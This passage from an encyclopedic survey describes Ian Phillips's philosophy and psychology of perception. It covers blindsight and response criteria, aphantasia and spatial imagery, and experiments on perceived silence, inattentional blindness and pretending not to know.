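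Michel and Lau ask why such motives would affect GY's reports of awareness but not his bets, and only for some stimuli. They also ask what evidence could persuade Phillips, since if no criterion effect can be perceptual, awareness can never differ between two conditions with the same sensitivity, and blindsight is ruled out in advance. Phillips does allow that his appeal to simplicity would fail if there were independent grounds for perceptual criteria. The illusions and the mouse experiments provide some, though none of them shows that GY's criterion is perceptual. Blindsight is therefore much weaker evidence for unconscious perception than most researchers assume, but Phillips has not shown that perception in blindsight is always conscious.

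The dispute also affects how researchers design experiments. Michel and Lau want them to hold the strength of the perceptual signal fixed when they study consciousness, and cite blindsight as proof that signal strength and consciousness can vary separately. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disagrees in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026). He points out that people are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night although their bones have not grown, yet it would be a mistake to study the effects of height by holding bone length fixed. So even if blindsight is genuine, signal strength might be part of what consciousness is.

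### Block and the default hypothesis

Phillips uses the term "the problem of the criterion" for the difficulty of telling unconscious perception from cautious reporting. In *Consciousness and Criterion* (2016) he raised it against Block, who had relied on two studies of people with neglect, a condition in which brain damage makes people ignore one side of space. Phillips argued that the problem is especially serious for Block, who thinks that people experience more than they can access and so has less reason than others to take a missing report as a sign of a missing experience.

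Block can avoid the problem by appealing to cases in which people fail even at forced choice, since no criterion can be hiding their sensitivity. Phillips then raises what he calls the problem of attribution. If a person cannot use the information to choose between two options, why attribute perception to the person instead of to some process in their visual system?

Block and the psychologist Robert Kentridge answered with evidence from DF, a patient who cannot recognise shapes. She fails when asked to judge or match the sizes of objects, but she opens her hand by the right amount when she reaches for one. The case helps Block because grasping is something a person does, and DF seems to do it without any experience of the object's size.

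In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021), Phillips replies that DF may be learning from touch. She can feel how big the object was each time she grasps it, but not when she does a matching task. Thomas Schenk used a mirror to remove this feedback and her view of the result, and found that she then grasped no better than her size estimates predicted. Phillips acknowledges that the interpretation of DF is still controversial.

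He wrote the article in reply to Jacob Berger and Myrto Mylopoulos, who think both psychology and common sense take unconscious perception for granted. Phillips thinks the burden of proof is on those who believe in it. One conscious signal explains performance in a wide range of tasks, and a theory with one signal is simpler than a theory with two.

Phillips applies this to an experiment by Megan Peters and Lau. People saw a tilted pattern in one of two intervals, judged its tilt for both intervals and bet on one of their judgements. As soon as they could judge the tilt better than chance, they could also bet better than chance. Berger and Mylopoulos suggest that unconscious perception gave people non-visual hunches about where to bet. Phillips considers this coherent but needlessly complicated. Although the experiment's conclusion supports his view, he also objects that the bets may only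 show which interval people thought contained the pattern.

Simplicity is a reason to start with one signal, but a weaker reason to assume that this signal is conscious at every strength, which Michel and Lau deny. In *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, Michel also argues that researchers can miss genuine unconscious perception.

### Aphantasia

Between 1% and 4% of people have aphantasia, meaning they report little or no voluntary mental imagery. Phillips counts himself among them. Researchers usually identify it with a questionnaire in which people picture scenes such as a rising sun and rate the vividness of sixteen images from 1 to 5. The lowest possible total, 16, means the person reported no image for any item.

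In *Aphantasia reimagined* (*Noûs*, 2026; online 2025), Phillips asks why people with aphantasia do so well on tasks that seem to require imagery. In one study, they were as accurate as others at deciding whether one shape was a rotated version of another. In another, people saw a striped patch for a quarter of a second and had to remember its tilt for nine seconds, with a mask to stop them from putting the tilt into words. Even people with the lowest possible questionnaire score did as well as everyone else.

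One explanation is that people with aphantasia have imagery but it is unconscious. Michel and colleagues proposed in 2025 that aphantasia is like blindsight in this respect. The philosopher Bence Nanay defines imagery as perceptual representation that sensory input does not directly trigger. Blomkvist (2025) explains in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?* that this definition does not require imagery to be conscious. Blomkvist thinks it is still unknown whether people with aphantasia have unconscious imagery.

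Phillips objects that people with aphantasia do not show the usual physical effects of imagery. When they try to imagine something bright, their pupils do not shrink. Frightening stories do not make them sweat, although frightening pictures do. And when each eye is shown a different pattern, they are no more likely to see first the one they tried to imagine beforehand. If they had unconscious imagery, it should produce at least some of these effects.

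He therefore believes that people who deny having imagery are partly right. Following a 2019 proposal by Olesya Blazhenkova and Ekaterina Pechenkova, he distinguishes visual-object imagery, which represents properties such as colour, brightness and texture, from spatial imagery, which represents locations, directions and shapes that one could also know by touch. Brain damage can impair either kind and spare the other. Phillips suggests that many people with aphantasia lack object imagery, which explains the missing physical effects, but have normal spatial imagery, which is enough to rotate a shape or remember a tilt.

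The questionnaire would miss this because it asks how closely an image resembles normal vision. In *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, a short letter of November 2025, Phillips notes that people with aphantasia score as well as others on questions about spatial imagery. They can also do some tasks that seem to need object imagery, such as comparing the colours of objects from memory. He suggests that they use general knowledge for these tasks, perhaps with help from spatial imagery. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test unless researchers can find tasks where general knowledge doesn't help.

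Drawing offers some further support. When people with aphantasia drew scenes from memory, they included fewer objects than others did, but placed them just as accurately and got their sizes right. Phillips warns against reading too much into the missing objects. The same people also drew fewer objects that had never been in the scene, so they may have been more cautious about what they drew.

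## Experiments with psychologists at Johns Hopkins

In his CV, Phillips lists himself and the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone as joint senior authors on four of their five experimental papers. In psychology the senior author usually supervises a project, while the first author, often a student or postdoctoral researcher, does most of the daily work. They have also written philosophy together, including a 2023 article in *Analysis* on visual adaptation and a *Science* review of Block's book on the border between seeing and thinking.

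Junior researchers do much of the practical work. Rui Zhe Goh ran the experiments on silence and analysed the data, and worked with Phillips and Firestone to design the experiments and write the paper. Yale Scientific described Goh as a doctoral student in philosophy and psychology, mentored by Phillips and Firestone. Matan Mazor programmed the games for a study of pretending, analysed the results and wrote the first draft. Phillips and Firestone helped develop the idea and the methods, and a grant to Firestone paid for the work. *Using pretense behavior to explore counterfactual self-simulation*, by Mazor, Firestone and Phillips, presented an early version in 2022, when Mazor was at Birkbeck, University of London. He now has a fellowship at All Souls, Phillips's old college. Makaela Nartker is first author on the study of inattentional blindness, and Hanbei Zhou on one about confidence.

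Phillips has also worked with two other senior psychologists at Johns Hopkins. Howard Egeth, who co-wrote an early study of inattentional blindness in 1997, joined Nartker's project. Phillips has studied the timing of vision with Jonathan Flombaum. In a 2020 conference abstract, they and a colleague argued that the apparent slowing of time happens in immediate memory rather than in perceptual experience. Phillips had deferred this problem in his philosophical work.

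### Hearing silence

Some philosophers think people hear only sounds and merely judge that it is silent when they hear nothing. Others think people can also hear silence. Phillips had discussed the question in a 2013 chapter, "Hearing and hallucinating silence". Goh came to the question through a koan that describes silence as the experience of time passing, according to a press report reprinted on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website.

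Goh, Phillips and Firestone (2023), in *The perception of silence*, used illusions of duration to study how the auditory system treats silence. One continuous tone seems longer than two short tones that take up the same total time. The usual explanation is that the auditory system divides its input into events, and one long event seems longer than two short ones. If silences produced the same illusion, this would suggest that the auditory system treats them as events too.

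The team recruited 1,000 people online for seven experiments, 100 for each of the first six and 400 for the last. Participants wore headphones and listened to background noise, such as a busy restaurant or a train, until they felt immersed in it. The noise then cut out either once or twice, with a brief return between the two silences. When the two sequences were equally long, people judged the single silence to be longer 66% of the time, the same figure as in the original experiment with tones.

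The single silence contained slightly more silence, so people might have been comparing amounts of silence instead of whole sequences. But they still tended to choose the single silence when the amounts were equal, for example when four seconds of silence was compared with a four-and-a-half-second sequence that included half a second of noise.

The returning noise might also have distracted people. To test this, the team played a bird's chirp in the middle of a silence, so that it sounded like a bird singing during one continuous silence. People held down a key to show how long each sequence lasted, and they held it longer for the silence with the bird than for two silences separated by the original noise.

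The next three experiments adapted a visual illusion in which two dots inside a rectangle look farther apart than two dots in empty space. People heard two tones, either during a gap in the noise or in silence with no noise before it. They judged the tones in the gap to be farther apart in time. This still happened when the team added a burst of noise to the comparison trials, to match the surprise of the noise cutting out, and when people gave all their answers with noise playing.

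In the last experiment, an organ note and the rumble of an engine played together. One of them dropped out four times, and then either the same sound or the other one dropped out. The unfamiliar silence seemed longer, so it could be about 66 milliseconds shorter than a familiar one and still seem to last as long.

Although people had to judge durations in all these experiments, Goh and colleagues argue that the illusions don't arise only in judgement, because memory distorts duration in the opposite direction. People tend to judge a remembered sequence as shorter if it contained fewer events, whereas here the single silence seemed longer. This is good evidence that the illusion arises in perception, but less clearly evidence that people perceive silence. An opponent could say that people hear the noise stop and start, that their auditory system marks the time in between as an event, and that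 they then judge this event to have been silent. Goh and colleagues suggest that the auditory system might represent a silence as an event without content, which would fit this reply. They also infer an experience from a representation, a step Phillips has often questioned when others take it.

The study covers only silences that interrupt a sound. Firestone told Scientific American that these are like holes: "Doughnut holes require a doughnut." Medical Xpress' *The sound of silence?* (2023) reported that the team planned to test silences with no sound before them. People may be unable to experience complete silence, since their own blood flow and breathing make noise.

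In "Event-based warping: a relative distortion of time within events" (2025), Goh, Zhou, Firestone and Phillips developed the idea behind the two-tone experiments. As the title indicates, they found that people's sense of time is distorted within an event relative to outside it. This finding is about how long things seem to last and does not test Phillips's philosophical claim about the order of experience.

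### Inattentional blindness

People concentrating on one thing often fail to report something else in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, people count the passes between basketball players, and about half fail to report a woman in a gorilla suit who walks through the scene. Most researchers conclude that these people did not see her, and some take this as evidence that consciousness requires attention. But researchers often test this by asking whether people noticed anything unusual, and, as in blindsight, people who saw something might say "no" out of caution.

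Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested this in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025). They recruited more than 25,000 people online and kept about 19,000 after exclusions. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared near the edge of the display for a fifth of a second. Afterwards, 107 of the 374 people said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. They were right 64% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if they had all been guessing.

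An object is unexpected only the first time it appears, so each person could give only one useful answer. The team pooled the answers and analysed them as if they came from one observer, whom they call a "super subject". The results therefore describe the group and cannot show that any particular person who denied noticing the line had perceived it.

In the other experiments, the team varied the object and the questions. The last two used a harder task, in which people counted how often moving squares bounced off the walls of a box while an extra shape crossed the display for five seconds.

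| Experiment | People analysed | Unexpected object | Denied noticing it | Sensitivity (d′) of those who denied noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 374 | Red line | 28.6% | Side 0.51 |
| 2 | 1,261 | Red or blue line | 27.7% | Colour 0.38 |
| 3 | 5,296 | Red line | 30.9% | Side 0.34 (only the 204 who were highly confident) |
| 4 | 1,278 | Black or white shape | 57.3% | Colour 0.82, shape 0.21, side 0.07 |
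| 5 | 10,830 | Orange or green shape | 29.0% | Colour 0.12, shape 0.23, side 0.03 |

All these values are significantly above zero except those for side in the last two experiments. The high value for colour in the fourth experiment is probably inflated. People were more likely to miss a shape whose colour differed from that of the squares they were counting, and those who noticed nothing may have used this to guess the colour. The team corrected for this in the fifth experiment, where a d′ of 0.12 for colour corresponds to only about 52% correct answers, and 0.23 for shape to about 55%.

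To measure bias, the researchers also questioned people who had been shown no extra object. In the fifth experiment, 7% of these people said they had noticed something, compared with 71% of those shown the extra shape. These rates give a conservative criterion, 0.45 above neutral, which means that people leaned toward saying they had noticed nothing.

In a report published by *eLife*, one reviewer doubted that this figure means much. With the same 71%, a neutral criterion would require 29% of the people who were shown nothing extra to say that they had noticed something, which is hard to imagine. Nartker and colleagues replied that signal detection theory applies whenever people have to tell two kinds of event apart, and that even 7% was a surprisingly high rate of false alarms. The calculation is sound, but it does not show that people were holding back something they had experienced. As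 Michel and Lau suggested about blindsight, a signal might be too weak to produce any experience and still improve a guess.

The same reviewer thought the results called for only a modest correction. In the first experiment, 39 of the people who denied noticing the line chose the wrong side. If about as many chose the right side by luck, that leaves 29 people who may have seen it. Counting them as having noticed the line lowers the rate of inattentional blindness from 29% to 21%. In the fifth experiment, the same correction changes the rate by less than three percentage points.

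Nartker and colleagues reject this calculation because it assumes that each person either saw the line or did not. They think perception comes in degrees. Everyone may receive a signal that is more or less noisy, and some people with a useful signal will still answer wrongly. On this view, inattention weakens perception without eliminating it. The pooled data fit this view, but they would also fit a mixture of people who saw the object and people who saw nothing.

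The third experiment was meant to show that the effect did not come only from people who were unsure of their "no". The 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still did better than chance at naming the side. The reviewer pointed out that 18 of them were also highly confident about the side, and suspected that these 18 had misread the confidence scale. The team replied that someone can be sure there was nothing there and also sure that, if there was something, it was on the left. They added that the group still did better than chance without these 18 people. The evidence about confident people is weaker than the result for this group suggests, because the 601 people who were one step less confident did no better than chance. When the team combined the two groups, as planned in advance, the result fell just short of significance.

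Another reviewer, the psychologist Michael Cohen, objected that many earlier researchers had asked follow-up questions too. Nartker and colleagues replied that most of these were yes-or-no questions, which are open to the same bias, or were too difficult to reveal slight sensitivity. Egeth's own 1997 study had included a two-option question that 55% of people answered correctly. The team suggested that a larger sample might have shown this result to be better than chance.

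Cohen also asked whether the correct answers might come from unconscious processing, which many researchers think occurs when a mask hides an image. The first version of the paper stated that "the inattentionally blind can see after all". The authors removed this sentence and now call their claim about awareness "tentative and secondary" to the finding of sensitivity. The editors first called the evidence "incomplete" and, after the revision, "convincing".

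The authors still prefer the conscious interpretation. They say that people's deliberate judgements about an object's colour or position are evidence of conscious perception unless there is a good reason to think otherwise. In their reply to Cohen, they suggest that someone who misses the gorilla may have seen it as a smudge. The experiments do not test the presumption that such judgements are conscious, which repeats Phillips's argument about the burden of proof. But they do weaken the case for saying that consciousness requires attention, because that case relied on people having perceived nothing.

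Confidence matters in this debate, but researchers usually have to ask people to rate it. In a 2025 conference talk, *Response duration*, Zhou, Goh and colleagues drew attention to how long a response lasts, as opposed to how long a person takes to begin it. In their 2026 *PNAS* paper, "Response duration tracks confidence", they report that this duration varies with people's confidence. Researchers could therefore use it to estimate confidence without asking, though it would not tell them whether an unconfident person had a faint experience or none.

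### Pretending not to know

To act surprised at a party they already know about, people have to work out how they would behave if they did not know. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) tested how well people can do this by having 500 people play Battleship and 501 play Hangman online. Players in this version of Battleship search a grid of 25 squares for three hidden ships, and Hangman players guess letters to find a hidden word. Each person played five normal games and five in which they could see the answer throughout but had to play as if they could not.

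The pretenders imitated normal play well. In Battleship, they made 15.8 guesses on average, compared with 16.1 in normal games. In Hangman, they made about one more wrong guess than genuine players, but they made more mistakes on the words that genuine players found harder. The correlation between a word's difficulty in pretend and normal games was 0.97.

Even their wrong guesses tended to be sensible. After hitting both squares of a small boat, genuine Battleship players often checked whether they had hit part of the larger submarine. They did so 52% of the time if they had not yet sunk the submarine, but only 4% if they had. For pretenders, who knew where everything was, the figures were 22% and 4%.

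When other participants watched replays and tried to tell pretend games from normal ones, they were right 51% of the time, no better than chance. A simple computer classifier did better, with 72% in Battleship and 60% in Hangman, because pretenders made systematic mistakes. Genuine Battleship players made successful guesses about 109 milliseconds faster than unsuccessful ones, but pretenders exaggerated the difference to 293 milliseconds. Pretend games were also too similar to one another, with fewer very lucky or unlucky ones.

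Some Hangman players had to continue a half-finished game in which the word was a fruit and the letters showed "_A_A_A". Among those who did not know the answer, 90% guessed B or N, as people would if they thought of "banana". Other players knew the answer but pretended not to. When the answer was "banana", 78% of them guessed B or N, but when it was "papaya", only 29% did. Many in the "papaya" group avoided P, so they seem to have realised that "papaya" would be hard to guess, but they did not realise that "banana" would have come to mind first.

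Mazor and colleagues conclude that people use a simplified model of their own minds to work out what they would do. The main alternative explanation is that pretenders put the answer out of their minds and then played normally. The researchers cannot fully exclude this, but they point out that the answer stayed on the screen and that Hangman players had to type the word before they began. The main results also held without the few people who said they had tried to ignore the answer. Ignoring the answer would not easily explain why pretenders exaggerated their timing or made their games so alike.

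It is less certain that people were simulating *themselves*. Pretenders were told they would earn a bonus if their games resembled those of other people who had no hints. Someone who wanted the bonus might have imagined a typical player instead, and would have had good reason to avoid unusually lucky or unlucky games.
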